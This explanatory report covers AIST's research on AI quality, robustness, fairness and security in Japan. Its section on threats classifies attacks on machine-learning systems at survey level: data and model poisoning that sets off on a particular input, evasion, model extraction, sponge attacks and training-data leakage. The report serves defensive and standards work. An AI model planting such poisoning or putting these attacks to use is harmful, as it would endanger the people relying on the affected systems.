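# AIST's research on reliable, robust and explainable AI

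## The groups, their funding and their shared framework for AI quality

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) is a public research institute in Japan. Some of its computer scientists study whether people can depend on software that has learned its behaviour from data. Engineers usually check a program by comparing what it does with a written specification. Software that learns from data often has no full specification, because nobody can write down every rule for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post, for example.

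AIST studies robustness, which is how well a model keeps working correctly when its inputs or conditions change, and explainability, which is how well people can understand why a system gave a particular output. It also studies the data that models learn from and attacks on models. Since 2020 it has published guidelines that cover these subjects in a single framework for AI quality.

### The units and the people

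Three AIST units share the research on reliable, robust and explainable AI. The Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) covers the widest range of subjects. The eleven teams listed in AIST's *Research Teams* work on language, computer vision, machine-learning theory, biological data, robots and more. None has reliability as its sole subject, so AIRC's contributions come from projects with other purposes. Hirokazu Nosato's team, for instance, develops AI for medical diagnosis and infrastructure inspection, where users have good reason to ask why a system flagged an image.

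The Cyber Physical Security Research Center (CPSEC) studies attacks and defences, and a good deal of cryptography. AIST founded it on 1 November 2018 and reorganised it as a research institute in April 2025, according to AIST's news list (*お知らせ一覧*). A group on the security of autonomous systems joined it a year later.

The Continuum Computing Trustworthiness Research Group, led by Yusuke Kawamoto, works mainly on reliability. It was once part of AIST's Digital Architecture Research Center and is now part of the Intelligent Platforms Research Institute (IPRI), which AIST set up in April 2025. AIST's *Introduction* to IPRI lists 31 full-time researchers, or 160 members including those with concurrent posts, and AI safety management as one of the institute's three areas. According to AIST's *Continuum Computing Trustworthiness Research Group*, the group writes quality guidelines, develops ways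 to evaluate AI systems, works on standards, and uses formal methods (mathematical modelling and proof) on software that must handle uncertainty.

Yutaka Oiwa, IPRI's deputy director, heads the current AI safety research project. Yoshiki Seo, who has long been involved in the guideline work, is a standardisation officer in another AIST division. Both are members of the trustworthiness group, so AIST's organisation chart doesn't reliably show who works together.

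### Two NEDO commissions

The two main research contracts came from NEDO, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, a government agency. The earlier one belonged to a programme on AI that "evolves with people", which ran from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024 and cost 13.85 billion yen. That sum paid for far more than AI quality. NEDO's final evaluation, *人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業* (2025), lists 19 themes under three research items: AI that learns together with people, methods for evaluating and managing trustworthy AI, and AI that is easy to build and deploy. AIST alone carried out the item on evaluation and management. Explainable AI was part of the item on learning together with people, and NEDO divided that work among AIST and several universities and companies.

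The commissioned work on quality ended with fiscal 2023, and AIST continued it at its own expense in 2024. NEDO had asked for at least three cases of companies using the quality methods in practice. It reports a two-digit number of cases, more than 100 engineers trained, and a finished test platform called Qunomon. These figures measure uptake, not whether the companies' products improved.

The later commission dealt with AI safety and ran from 23 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 under Oiwa. AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"* sets out its three research items:

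- technology for evaluating and managing the safety of data, trained models and whole AI systems;
- safety evaluation for AI products and services in everyday living spaces;
- guidelines, explanations of how to apply them, and international standards.

IPRI handled all of the work on guidelines and standards and part of the other work. AIRC, CPSEC, AIST's intelligent systems department, the company Citadel AI and four universities also took part.

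### From one guideline to three

AIST's interest in AI quality goes back to about 2015, according to Oiwa's *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026). In 2018 the institute formed a committee with quality managers and AI developers from more than ten Japanese companies, and it has met almost weekly since. The committee's first product was AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2020), or "Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline", released on 30 June 2020. AIST's English web page, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, lists revisions in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The latest English version there is the third edition, of January 2023.

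All of these editions deal mainly with models that classify or predict. Generative AI broke two of their assumptions, so AIST published a separate text, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), in May 2025. A company that trains a large general-purpose model does not know what it will be used for, as the trainer of a classifier does, and the firms that build products on the model take no part in its training. A generative model can also reproduce pieces of its training data, whereas a classifier outputs a label from a known list. A third text, AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), followed on 30 March 2026 as a product of the AI safety commission. It covers multimodal AI, here meaning systems that take in images and text together and produce text.

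All the guidelines are voluntary, and their "normative" clauses apply only to companies that adopt them. Other bodies have also used the scheme. NEDO reports that much of it went into ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in January 2024. Plant-safety guidelines from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) use the same method to assess AI reliability as AIST's first edition. The *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has an appendix on the fourth edition.

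### Three layers of quality

Konishi, Oiwa and Seo (2022) point out in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* that companies turn to machine learning for tasks so complex that even the specification is hard to settle, which makes ordinary quality control difficult to apply. AIST therefore starts from the result users need and works back to what developers can control.

Quality in use is the quality the whole AI system delivers to its users. External quality is the quality the machine-learning component must have for the system to deliver quality in use. Internal quality consists of properties of the data, model, program and operation that developers can measure or inspect, and then improve. Developers derive the component's goals from the system's use and the data's goals from the component's, then have to show that these goals are met in the reverse order, starting with the data.

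The step from internal to external quality needs the most care. In its multimodal guideline, AIST assumes that better internal quality indirectly brings about external quality. The fourth edition of AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023) adds that an external quality need not be captured by a single measurement. For example, a developer who has shown that the training data includes plenty of rainy nights still has to argue that the resulting detector is good enough.

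The 2026 text has five external qualities:

- **Risk avoidance:** the component's errors do not injure people or cause serious economic loss.
- **AI performance:** the component does well on average, which is what matters most in, say, forecasting a shop's sales.
- **Fairness:** the component does not treat cases differently because of features that the requirements rule out, such as sex or race in hiring.
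- **Privacy:** developers and operators handle personal data properly and within the law.
- **AI security:** attackers cannot exploit the trained model to spoil the other four.

The list has grown, but *ML Quality Management Guideline* (2025), the entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still includes only safety, performance and fairness.

### A pedestrian detector, layer by layer

AIST illustrates the scheme with the module that recognises objects in a self-driving car's camera images, and names pedestrians among the things such a car must avoid. If the module detected only pedestrians, the quality in use would be the car's ability to avoid hitting people in conditions fit for driving, which also depends on the brakes, other sensors and perhaps a human driver. The external quality would be the detector's contribution, which is to recognise pedestrians correctly in all the weather and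 at all the hours that the designers expect.

Developers next decide how strict to be. AIST has seven levels for risk avoidance, from 0 to 4 with two fractional steps, and the level depends on how bad the harm could be and whether a person could step in to prevent it. A slight injury that a human supervisor can prevent rates 0.2. If an error could kill someone, developers must first apply IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and use its rating. If the result is 3 or 4, AIST offers no criteria and advises redesigning the system to rely less on the learned component.

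The fourth edition's strictest requirements for analysing the problem, designing the data and covering the situations are those for level 1. The committee says only that it will consider what to add for levels 2 to 4, where a pedestrian detector is likely to fall.

The level then sets targets for the internal qualities, of which the 2026 text lists nine. The definitions in the table follow the fourth edition, and the right-hand column applies them to the detector.

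| Internal quality | Meaning | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of problem analysis | Developers have identified the situations that the system will meet | They list time of day, weather, backlight and speed |
| Sufficiency of data design | They have chosen which combinations of conditions need data | "Night and rain" becomes a case of its own |
| Dataset coverage | Each chosen case has enough data, without gaps | Rainy-night images show many kinds of people and streets |
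| Dataset uniformity | Situations appear in the data about as often as in reality | Snow is as rare in the data as on the road |
| Data adequacy | Each item suits the purpose, with a correct label and no tampering | No cyclist carries the label "pedestrian" |
| Model correctness | The model responds as expected to data in the prepared datasets | It finds the pedestrians in the test images |
| Model stability | The model responds as expected to inputs outside those datasets | It finds a pedestrian in a street it has never seen |
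| Program reliability | The surrounding software works correctly | The answer arrives before the car has to brake |
| Maintainability in operation | Quality lasts through the period of use | Detection holds up after a change of camera |

The fourth edition keeps these nine and adds five more, including a preliminary study of the problem and continuous monitoring once the system is running.

In data design, the number of possible combinations of conditions grows quickly. AIST's example is a sales forecaster for a shop, with five kinds of day, five kinds of weather, seven times of day, four seasons, and a local event or none. These make 1,400 combinations, and real projects can reach a million. Instead of covering them all, developers can use pairwise coverage, a rule from software testing that requires every value of one condition to occur with every value of each other condition, but doesn't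 require every combination of three. The shop then has 205 pairs to cover, and one data item counts towards several of them. Because this can miss a dangerous combination of three conditions, AIST suggests covering triples as well for more serious risks.

Coverage and uniformity can also conflict. It snows in Tokyo on one or two days a year. A car that must recognise traffic lights and pedestrians in snow needs more snowy images than a proportional sample would contain. For the sales forecaster, extra snow data may worsen the forecasts for all other days and lower the average profit. Which property should take priority depends on the external quality required, so developers could hardly decide from the data alone.

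All this assumes that developers have access to the data and the model. Many now buy a large model and can use it only through an interface. For them, AIST shifts the work to the software around the model: prompt wording, retrieval of reference documents, output filters, and a log detailed enough to retrace any answer. The pass-or-fail judgement then applies to the whole system.

### Where robustness, data, security and explainability belong

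In this scheme, robustness is an internal quality called stability. AIST counts two kinds of failure against it, and testing for one gives little information about the other. The first is poor generalisation, when a model does badly on ordinary inputs that its data did not include. The second is unpredictable behaviour on adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the model.

AIST also treats data quality as internal, and as a means to an end. A dataset is therefore good or bad only for a particular purpose, and good labels can become wrong when requirements change.

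Security is an external quality that protects the other four. AIST gives it no levels of its own. Instead, developers assess security risks according to how much the other qualities matter. This quality covers only harm that passes through the trained model, so it includes training data doctored to corrupt what a model learns, but not a break-in at the computers that hold the data, which conventional security handles. Most of the defences fall under the internal qualities, especially data adequacy and model stability. Defences can also have side effects, as hardening a model against adversarial inputs may make it easier to extract private information from it. The 2026 edition leaves the security of multimodal AI for the next version.

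Explainability is not one of the five. In the fourth edition, AIST distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Explaining why a system deserves trust is the aim of quality management as a whole. Explaining how a model reaches its outputs is one possible means to that end. It helps in checking fairness and stability, but AIST considered it too immature in 2023 to require. The committee also doubted that it would be enough, because even ordinary programs, whose logic engineers can follow completely, fail in sufficiently complex environments.

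In its generative AI guideline, AIST instead uses a longer list of qualities, closer to general software standards. This list puts explainability under "interaction", with accessibility and controllability, and robustness under reliability. The multimodal guideline returned to the five qualities. Its only remaining demand for explainability is more modest. When a use calls for evidence, the output should let readers tell which statements the image supports.

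## Mathematical specifications, proofs and threat analysis

AIST's guidelines ask developers to show that a model responds as expected to inputs outside its datasets. Proving this requires an exact definition of "as expected", a problem Yusuke Kawamoto of the trustworthiness group has worked on since 2019.

### Requirements as formulas

In *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019), Kawamoto proposed writing a classifier's requirements in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. A fuller version appeared in 2020 as *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*.

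In this logic, a formula is true or false of a whole test dataset. Each item in the dataset consists of an input, the label a human would give it, and the label the classifier gives it. The simplest formulas set limits on a probability. One might require a pedestrian detector to have a recall above 0.9, meaning it finds more than 90% of the pedestrians present. Another operator restricts a formula to part of the data. Kawamoto's example is a detector with a recall of 0.95 on sunny days and 0.8 on snowy days. A single formula can require a recall above 0.9 in every listed kind of weather, and this detector would fail it. Checking such a formula is quick, since the time grows in proportion to the number of items.

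Defining robustness requires an operator that means "in every dataset close to this one". Two datasets are close if changing each input by at most ε turns one into the other. A classifier is robust if, with probability at least 1−α, the label stays correct under every input change of at most ε. The definition excludes changes that would also make a human see something else.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, each with a pedestrian, and the detector finds 950 of them. For 60 of those 950, some change no larger than ε hides the pedestrian from the detector but not from a human. In the worst case, the detector therefore finds 890 pedestrians, a recall of 0.89, which meets the requirement for α = 0.12 but not for α = 0.1. A tester who only added random noise of the same size might find a harmful change for just 5 of the 60 images, measure a recall of 0.945, and pass the detector at α = 0.1.

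Written this way, robustness is recall in the worst case. Kawamoto noticed that other measures could have worst-case versions too, and had not found these in earlier work. One is the robustness of precision, the share of the detector's alarms that are correct. A car needs robust recall to avoid hitting pedestrians, and robust precision to avoid braking suddenly when nothing is there and being hit from behind.

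Fairness formulas compare groups instead of nearby datasets. Group fairness up to a bias of ε means that, for any set of outputs, the two groups' probabilities of getting an output in that set differ by at most ε. If a lender's model approved 60% of one group and 52% of another, it would satisfy a limit of 0.1 but not one of 0.05. These formulas cover only the outputs. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) describes Kawamoto's account as very similar to its own if one ignores actions. The later paper adds actions, plans and beliefs about beliefs.

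Kawamoto states that the logic specifies requirements but provides no method for checking or meeting them. The robustness formulas are especially hard to check because there are far too many nearby datasets to test in practical time. They also depend on how one measures the size of a change. The usual measures compare images pixel by pixel, so a slight rotation or snowfall can count as a huge change even though a human hardly notices it. A detector could therefore satisfy the formula and still fail in snow. The formulas are also limited by the quality of the human labels they rely on.

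### Bounds for classifiers with altered weights

Yoshinao Isobe of CPSEC calculates statistical bounds for changes to a classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, rather than to its inputs. These bounds carry a small chance of being wrong because nobody can test every possible change. Weights might change, for example, because a chip stores them less precisely or an attacker tampers with them.

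Random trials are a poor way to find the most harmful change, so *Estimating Generalization Error Bounds for Worst Weight-Perturbed Neural Classifiers* (Isobe, 2024) combines them with a gradient-based search, which follows the direction in which errors grow fastest. A 2025 AIST poster suggests that random trials alone could take ten billion samples or more.

A harmful change to an image may exist even when the search finds none. Random trials then limit how common such changes can be. In the poster's worked example, the search finds nothing for 800 images, and the tester wants to rule out that more than 2% of the allowed changes are harmful for any of them. If more than 2% were harmful for some image, the chance that *m* random trials all missed them would be below 0.98^*m*. The chance of such a miss on at least one of the 800 images is at most 800 × 0.98^*m*. The tester wants 90% confidence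 overall and allots half of the remaining 10% to this step, so this number must not exceed 0.05, which requires 480 trials per image.

The other half covers the step from the test images to unseen ones. AIST applied the method to NASNet-Large, an image classifier, with 1,000 test images and weight changes of up to 0.03%. It found that 31.8% of the test images were at risk, including those the classifier got wrong even without weight changes. With at least 90% confidence, the share among all images from the same source is at most 35.7%. The extra 3.9 points reflect the size of the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for sampling error, gives the same margin and implies that cutting it to one point would take about 15,000 images.

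The calculation assumes that test images and future images come independently from the same distribution. If developers test on summer images and the car then drives in snow, the 35.7% bound no longer applies. An image also counts as safe even if up to 1.4% of the allowed weight changes cause an error, and an attacker could look for those changes. Lowering this threshold requires more trials, and one setting already took about 100 minutes for another classifier, Xception, on a 16-core processor.

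The bounds can still distinguish models that ordinary tests cannot. AIST's free tool for these calculations, *WP-GEB-Estimator-2* (2024), includes an example of two classifiers that make the same number of errors when their weights are unchanged. The one trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, is more robust to weight changes. The worst-case bound starts to rise at weight changes about a hundred times smaller than the average-case bound does, so a classifier that tolerates random noise may still be vulnerable to deliberate tampering.

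None of this directly limits the effect of altering an image. A technical report from AIST covers a different measure, the maximum safe radius, which is the largest distance from an input within which no change misleads the model.

### Training a network towards a formula

Reynald Affeldt, also in the trustworthiness group, studies how to train a network to meet a requirement. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A differentiable logic translates a formula into a loss.

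Suppose the outputs for an original image and an altered one may differ by at most 0.1. In the logic STL, the score is this limit minus the actual difference. If the outputs differ by 0.3, the score is −0.2, and the goal of training is to raise it above zero. Real requirements combine many conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and different logics score these combinations differently.

*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) compares six of these logics using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The table gives the main results.

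| Logic | A formula that scores "true" is true | Improving any one condition raises the score of "and" | "p and p" scores the same as "p" | Grouping of conditions makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yager | No | No | No | Yes |
| Product | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DL2 | Yes, without "not" | Yes | No | Yes |
| STL | Yes, without "not" | Yes | Yes | No |

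The first property is soundness, which Łukasiewicz logic lacks. Under the paper's definitions, the false statement "3 is at most 1" scores 0.5. The logic scores "or" by adding the two scores, up to a maximum of 1, so "3 is at most 1, or 3 is at most 1" scores 1, which means "true". A network could therefore get the maximum score while violating its requirement.

The second property, called shadow-lifting, matters for training. Gödel logic scores "and" by taking the lower of the two values. If two conditions score 0.9 and 0.5, raising the 0.9 to 1 leaves the result at 0.5, so the improvement isn't rewarded in training. Product logic multiplies the two values, so the same change raises the result from 0.45 to 0.5.

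Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed the STL scoring, had already proved that no logic can have all of the last three properties. Affeldt and colleagues consider soundness and shadow-lifting essential, which leaves product logic, DL2 and STL. The choice among these depends on the requirement. For example, DL2 may be ideal for a requirement that avoids "not", if it is acceptable for a repeated condition to count twice.

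Checking the proofs in Coq exposed an error in earlier work by some of the same researchers, who had argued on paper, by analogy with the other logics, that Yager logic was sound. The published proof of shadow-lifting for STL covered only one of two difficult cases, and Affeldt and colleagues supplied the other. They also had to remove negation from STL to prove it sound, because a statement such as "3 equals 3" and its negation both score exactly zero in STL, so both would count as true.

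In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) added rules for deriving one formula from another in DL2 and in a limiting version of STL, and proved that the rules never lead from a higher score to a lower one. However, the limiting version takes the minimum for "and", the same operation that prevents Gödel logic from having shadow-lifting. They doubt that the full version of STL can have such rules. They also changed the definitions of the logics, and left for later work whether a true score still guarantees truth once formulas contain comparisons between numbers.

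All these proofs concern the translation from formula to score. They don't model a neural network or show that training will reach a good score. A network that scores well on every training example may violate the requirement on other inputs, so developers would still need a separate verification tool after training. Even a flawless translation won't cover a dangerous situation that the original formula leaves out.

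### Threats, weaknesses and countermeasures

A robustness formula covers only attackers who alter the inputs of a finished model. Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) set out to classify the other kinds in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*. They designed the classification to fit AIST's quality guideline and used the vocabulary of ISO 27000, the international standards for information security. In these standards, an asset is anything worth protecting, a vulnerability is a weakness in an asset, and a control is a measure against the risk that someone exploits a vulnerability.

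The researchers sort damage into two broad classes. In one, the system malfunctions or runs out of computing resources. In the other, it leaks information about the model, its training data or something else confidential. They then sort attacks by when they happen:

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker does | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Data poisoning | Tampers with training data or its source | Malfunction, exhausted resources or leaks |
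| Development | Model poisoning | Tampers with a model or the software that trains it | Malfunction, exhausted resources or leaks |
| Operation | Exploiting a poisoned model | Sends inputs that set off the earlier tampering | Malfunction, exhausted resources or leaks |
| Operation | Model extraction | Queries the model to learn its properties or copy what it does | Leaks about the model |
| Operation | Evasion | Sends inputs altered to mislead the model | Malfunction |
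| Operation | Sponge attack | Sends inputs that are very costly to process | Exhausted resources |
| Operation | Training-data leakage | Queries the model to learn about its training data | Leaks of training data |

Companies also pass models to one another, with the risk that the supplier has poisoned the model or that the recipient will try to recover the supplier's training data from it.

The table shows why testing a finished model is not enough. An attacker may poison the data long before the car is on the road, and the model may behave normally until it receives a particular input. To help developers work out who could do what, Kawamoto and colleagues list twelve assets, from data sources to the system's output, and twelve kinds of people who might handle them. Several assets can come from more than one party, such as a dataset that may come from an outside supplier or from the developer.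 Counting these alternatives gives 576 possible arrangements, each with its own set of potential attackers. Nobody is in charge of some assets, such as the roadside scenes that a self-driving car films.

The researchers group countermeasures by the asset each protects, so that developers can add a second defence where the first may fail. They consider a second defence necessary because no known learning algorithm produces a model that handles every adversarial input correctly. A program that restricts the model's inputs can reduce the danger without changing the model. Some poisoned models also escape detection, so developers may need to process an untrusted dataset or ready-made model before use, even when their checks find nothing wrong. The survey also marks where countermeasures needed more study.

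A classification of this kind proves nothing about any particular system. It gives no method for estimating how likely an attack is, and nobody can show that the list is complete. It covers only deliberate attacks on models that learn from labelled examples held in one place. It leaves out ordinary break-ins, as does the guideline's idea of AI security, along with accidents, reinforcement learning and training spread over several organisations. A company that used it as a full checklist for a present-day AI agent would miss many risks.

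Much of the material also went into the fourth edition of AIST's guideline. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a later guide to attacks, says the edition offers substantial insights but spreads its explanation of each attack over many nested subsections, which can make an attack hard to follow.

### Training on data that the servers cannot read

CPSEC's cryptographers address data leakage by keeping data hidden during computation. *Adam in Private* (Attrapadung, Hamada et al., 2021), a joint paper by AIST and the telecoms company NTT, shows how three servers can train a neural network on data that none of them can read.

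The data owners split each number into random-looking shares and send them to the servers. One server can learn nothing about a number from its shares, but any two servers could combine theirs to reconstruct it. The servers perform the training calculations on the shares, exchanging messages when necessary.

Addition is easy in this form, but modern training also needs division, square roots and exponentials, which are hard. Adam, a widely used method for updating a network's weights, uses division and square roots. Earlier systems mostly used simpler training methods or replaced the hard functions with approximations, which can make the model less accurate. Attrapadung and colleagues instead designed protocols for the original functions.

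Their method for division gives an idea of the difficulty. The servers calculate with remainders, as on a clock. Take a clock with 31 hours and a secret number 12, split into the shares 20 and 23. The shares add up to 43, which is 12 plus one full turn of the clock. Dividing each share by 4 and adding gives 10.75 instead of 3, because the servers have also divided the extra turn. The error is exactly 31/4, or 7.75. The protocol works out whether there was an extra turn, without revealing this to any server, and removes the error. (The numbers here are only an illustration, and the real clock is vastly larger.)

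On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the system reached 95.64% accuracy in 117 seconds. That matched the accuracy of ordinary training on readable data and took less than six times as long. Of two earlier systems, ABY3 needed up to 2,700 seconds to reach 94%, and FALCON took 780 seconds, not counting its preparatory phase. The speed advantage over FALCON was greater on larger networks. The system was 12 to 14 times faster on AlexNet and 46 to 48 times faster on VGG16, both image classifiers with millions of parameters. These networks are small by current standards, and the results don't show what resources private training of a large language model would need.

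The guarantee holds only if an attacker controls at most one of the three servers. If two of them collude, they can read everything, so security depends on the choice of operators as well as the mathematics. The researchers offer two versions. One protects the data from a server that follows the rules but tries to learn from what it sees. The other also protects against a server that breaks the rules. It does this by stopping the computation, so a cheating server can still block the training.

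Even if the data is hidden during training, anyone who can use the finished model could still attempt the training-data leakage attack in Kawamoto's classification. Hiding the data also doesn't remove any poisoned examples, and it makes them harder to spot because nobody can inspect them.

Attrapadung now leads CPSEC's Secure Platform Research Group. AIST's *Secure Platform Research Group* adds that a theoretical proof of security does not immediately mean that people can use a protocol with confidence. For instance, some schemes rely on a mathematical problem being hard, and someone has to estimate how hard it is for the key sizes in use. According to AIST, CPSEC also helped write a collection of real uses of computing on hidden data, first issued in October 2025, and a guideline for organisations that want to try it.

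### A new group and a national programme

An attacker who wants to stop a robot can combine an attack on its AI with a break-in or tampering with its hardware. CPSEC's Autonomous System Security Research Group, founded on 1 April 2026 at AIST's Kansai centre, aims to link the protection of information systems with that of sensors, robots and AI-based controllers, according to AIST's *Research Group Introduction*. The group is less than a year old, and this describes what it intends to do.

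AIST staff also help run a national research programme on AI security, with a budget of up to about 2.5 billion yen. Tsutomu Matsumoto, an AIST fellow, is its programme officer, and Yutaka Oiwa is one of eight advisers, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *人工知能（AI）が浸透するデータ駆動型の経済社会に必要なAIセキュリティ技術の確立*. The programme covers attacks on AI and the malicious use of AI. Its six listed projects include secure hardware for AI, medical AI that learns from several hospitals' data without pooling it, defences against fake information, and a platform for probing large language models for misalignment. The project leaders come from universities, the National Institute of Informatics and the research arm of the telecoms company KDDI, not AIST.

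## Tests and experiments on models and data

A detector can satisfy even the strictest of Kawamoto's formulas on a dataset with no snowy nights, so someone has to choose which situations to test. Takashi Kitamura of the trustworthiness group works on problems of this kind. AIST lists Kitamura's fields as software testing, formal methods and software engineering.

### Choosing the cases

Suppose a pedestrian detector has to work in three kinds of weather, at three times of day and on four types of road. These make 36 combinations, but 12 well-chosen cases cover every pair of conditions. In this set, each cell gives the time of day for one case:

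| | Main road | Side street | Country road | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Day | Dusk | Night | Day |
| **Rain** | Dusk | Night | Day | Dusk |
| **Snow** | Night | Day | Dusk | Night |

Covering every pair takes at least 12 cases, because weather and road type alone form 12 pairs and each case contains only one of those pairs. Each case is a kind of situation, so it still needs many images.

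The other 24 combinations remain untested, so a detector that fails only on side streets on snowy nights would pass. Testers of ordinary programs often accept this gap because most known faults depend on only one or two conditions, but a neural network's faults may not follow this pattern.

The same kind of counting can compare two datasets. One of AIST's published tests calculates "set difference combinatorial coverage", the share of one dataset's combinations that are missing from another. If the test images contain all 33 pairs in the example but the training images lack snow at night and rain in car parks, the result is 2/33, or about 6%. This shows the developer which combinations of conditions the training data lacks.

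Shin Nakajima of the National Institute of Informatics, a guest researcher in the trustworthiness group, is less sure about using combinations to find outliers, the rare items that differ from the rest of a dataset. In AIST's 2024 technical report on evaluating and improving machine-learning quality, Nakajima calls the approach useful in practice but doubts that an approximation based on a few chosen attributes will catch them. The approach also works only if someone has labelled the right attributes. For example, if nobody recorded whether pedestrians carry umbrellas, counting combinations won't show that the dataset lacks pedestrians with umbrellas.

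### From a requirement to a verdict

Qunomon, AIST's open test platform, runs checks like these. Its *List of published AITs* contains 24 test programs, which anyone can use or modify. Some examine datasets and others examine models. One is a checklist for judging whether developers have analysed the problem sufficiently.

One possible requirement is that small malicious changes to an image must not hide many pedestrians. The developer first has to turn this into a measurement and a limit, such as a rise of at most five percentage points in the share of missed objects. Qunomon has a suitable program for YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. The program alters the images by increasing amounts and records how far accuracy falls and how many more objects the detector misses.

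The developer supplies the model and images, selects the program and enters the limit as an acceptance criterion. According to Qunomon's *Execution of quality assessment*, the result is "OK" if the model meets all the criteria and "NG" if it misses any. "ERR" means the test itself failed, perhaps because the data had the wrong format. These results go into the quality report. Developers who need a different test can write one in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code and notes. Running the whole notebook generates a program for the platform, as Qunomon's *Unit test* explains.

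An "OK" means only that a number met the limit the developer chose. The published tests for language models are particularly limited. Four of the five (BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE) score how closely the wording matches a reference text, and the fifth measures how predictable the text is. An answer could match its reference almost word for word and still give the wrong dose of a medicine. None of the five checks for harmful answers.

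### What average accuracy hides

During discussions about quality at AIST, someone argued that industry would prefer a dependable 80% accuracy to 98% accuracy that might not hold on another dataset. In work described in the 2024 technical report, Masaki Onishi of AIST tested how much accuracy depends on the choice of training data.

Onishi used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and added mirrored and shifted copies to make 600,000 images, which represented every possible input to the model. Onishi then divided the original photographs into 60 training sets of 1,000, trained the same type of network on each set, and tested every network on all 600,000 images. Accuracy averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. It ranged from about 30% to about 42% depending on the training set, and a company that trained its network only once would not know where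 in this range its accuracy fell.

Onishi repeated the experiment with 17 kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied. Methods that covered or replaced part of an image raised the average accuracy and reduced the spread. Adding noise also tended to reduce the spread, but lowered accuracy somewhat. A ranking by average accuracy would therefore place noise below no augmentation, although a cautious buyer might prefer noise for its smaller spread.

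A hundred photographs per class is very few, and the simulated "world" contains only variants of the same 60,000 pictures, including those used for training. The experiment shows that the spread can be large, but gives little idea of its size for a well-trained network or for images from a new camera.

Augmentation also needs suitable settings, and finding them by trial and error is expensive. Tomoumi Takase of AIST compared 216 settings after only five passes through the training data instead of the usual 200, then completed the training with the most promising one. That takes about 1,280 passes instead of 43,200. Because accuracy after five passes is a poor guide to the final result, Takase multiplied it by two other measures:

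- **Affinity** is a normally trained network's accuracy on altered images, divided by its accuracy on the originals. It falls if the changes make the images hard to recognise.
- **Diversity** is the training error with altered images, divided by the error with the originals. It rises if the changes give the network more to learn. Takase gave it less weight because it is unstable early in training.

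The settings chosen this way came close to the best of all the candidates on several datasets.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal a bug in the training software. Nakajima put a bug into a training program and compared the resulting network with one from the correct program. Given enough neurons, the two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but the one from the faulty program was less confident of the right answer on images with missing patches. Nakajima could detect the difference from neuron coverage, the share of neurons in a chosen layer whose output exceeds a threshold. The standard deviation of this share, divided by its mean, was 0.22 for the faulty program and 0.09 for the correct one. A developer with only one program would still have to know what value to expect.

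To select training data, Nakajima then ranked the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST by the neuron coverage each produced. Networks trained on different blocks of 40,000 digits all had about 96% accuracy, but their robustness to noise, missing patches, rotation and other changes varied by around 10%. Digits from the middle of the ranking gave the best results, and Nakajima concluded that removing both extremes improves robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. That holds when one compares the blocks with each other, but a network trained on all 60,000 digits had reached 99% accuracy, so discarding a third of the data may have lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

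### Earlier experiments with fairness and synthetic images

AIST researchers were changing what models learn from data well before the quality guidelines. In 2012 Toshihiro Kamishima, Shotaro Akaho and Hideki Asoh of AIST, with Jun Sakuma of the University of Tsukuba, published a "prejudice remover" for classifiers. It adds a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + η × *R* + (λ/2) × ‖Θ‖²

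*R* estimates the mutual information between the model's decision and a sensitive attribute such as sex, which is how much one reveals about the other. The developer sets η to decide how much fairness counts. The last term is the usual penalty on large values of the model's weights, Θ.

Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants. *R* is zero if the model approves both groups at the same rate, about 0.003 if it approves 60% of one and 52% of the other, and about 0.046 if it approves 60% and 30%. A high η therefore pushes the approval rates closer together.

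In the 2012 experiments on US census records, a stronger penalty made predictions of income depend less on sex but also made them less accurate. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the recorded outcomes differ between the groups, because reproducing that difference makes a model more accurate. The penalty applies to groups as a whole, so it does not guarantee that two similar applicants receive the same decision. IBM later included the method in AI Fairness 360, its free fairness toolkit.

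Hirokatsu Kataoka and other AIRC researchers addressed problems with data by first training a model on pictures generated by mathematical formulas instead of photographs. *Development of AI That Does Not Require Collection of Large Amounts of Natural Images*, by Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, describes the method. The 2020 version used fractals. A program repeatedly applies a few simple geometric rules to a point, and the resulting points trace out a shape. Each set of rules defines a class, so every picture comes with a correct label and nobody has to collect or annotate anything. Developers then train the model further on real photographs for their intended task.

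In its summary, AIST claims that pre-training on formula-generated pictures gives accuracy equal to or better than pre-training on hand-labelled images. The 2020 results were more mixed, and pre-training on ImageNet photographs still did better on some tests, including CIFAR-100. Formula-generated pictures contain no private faces or offensive labels, but the photographs used in the second stage of training may.

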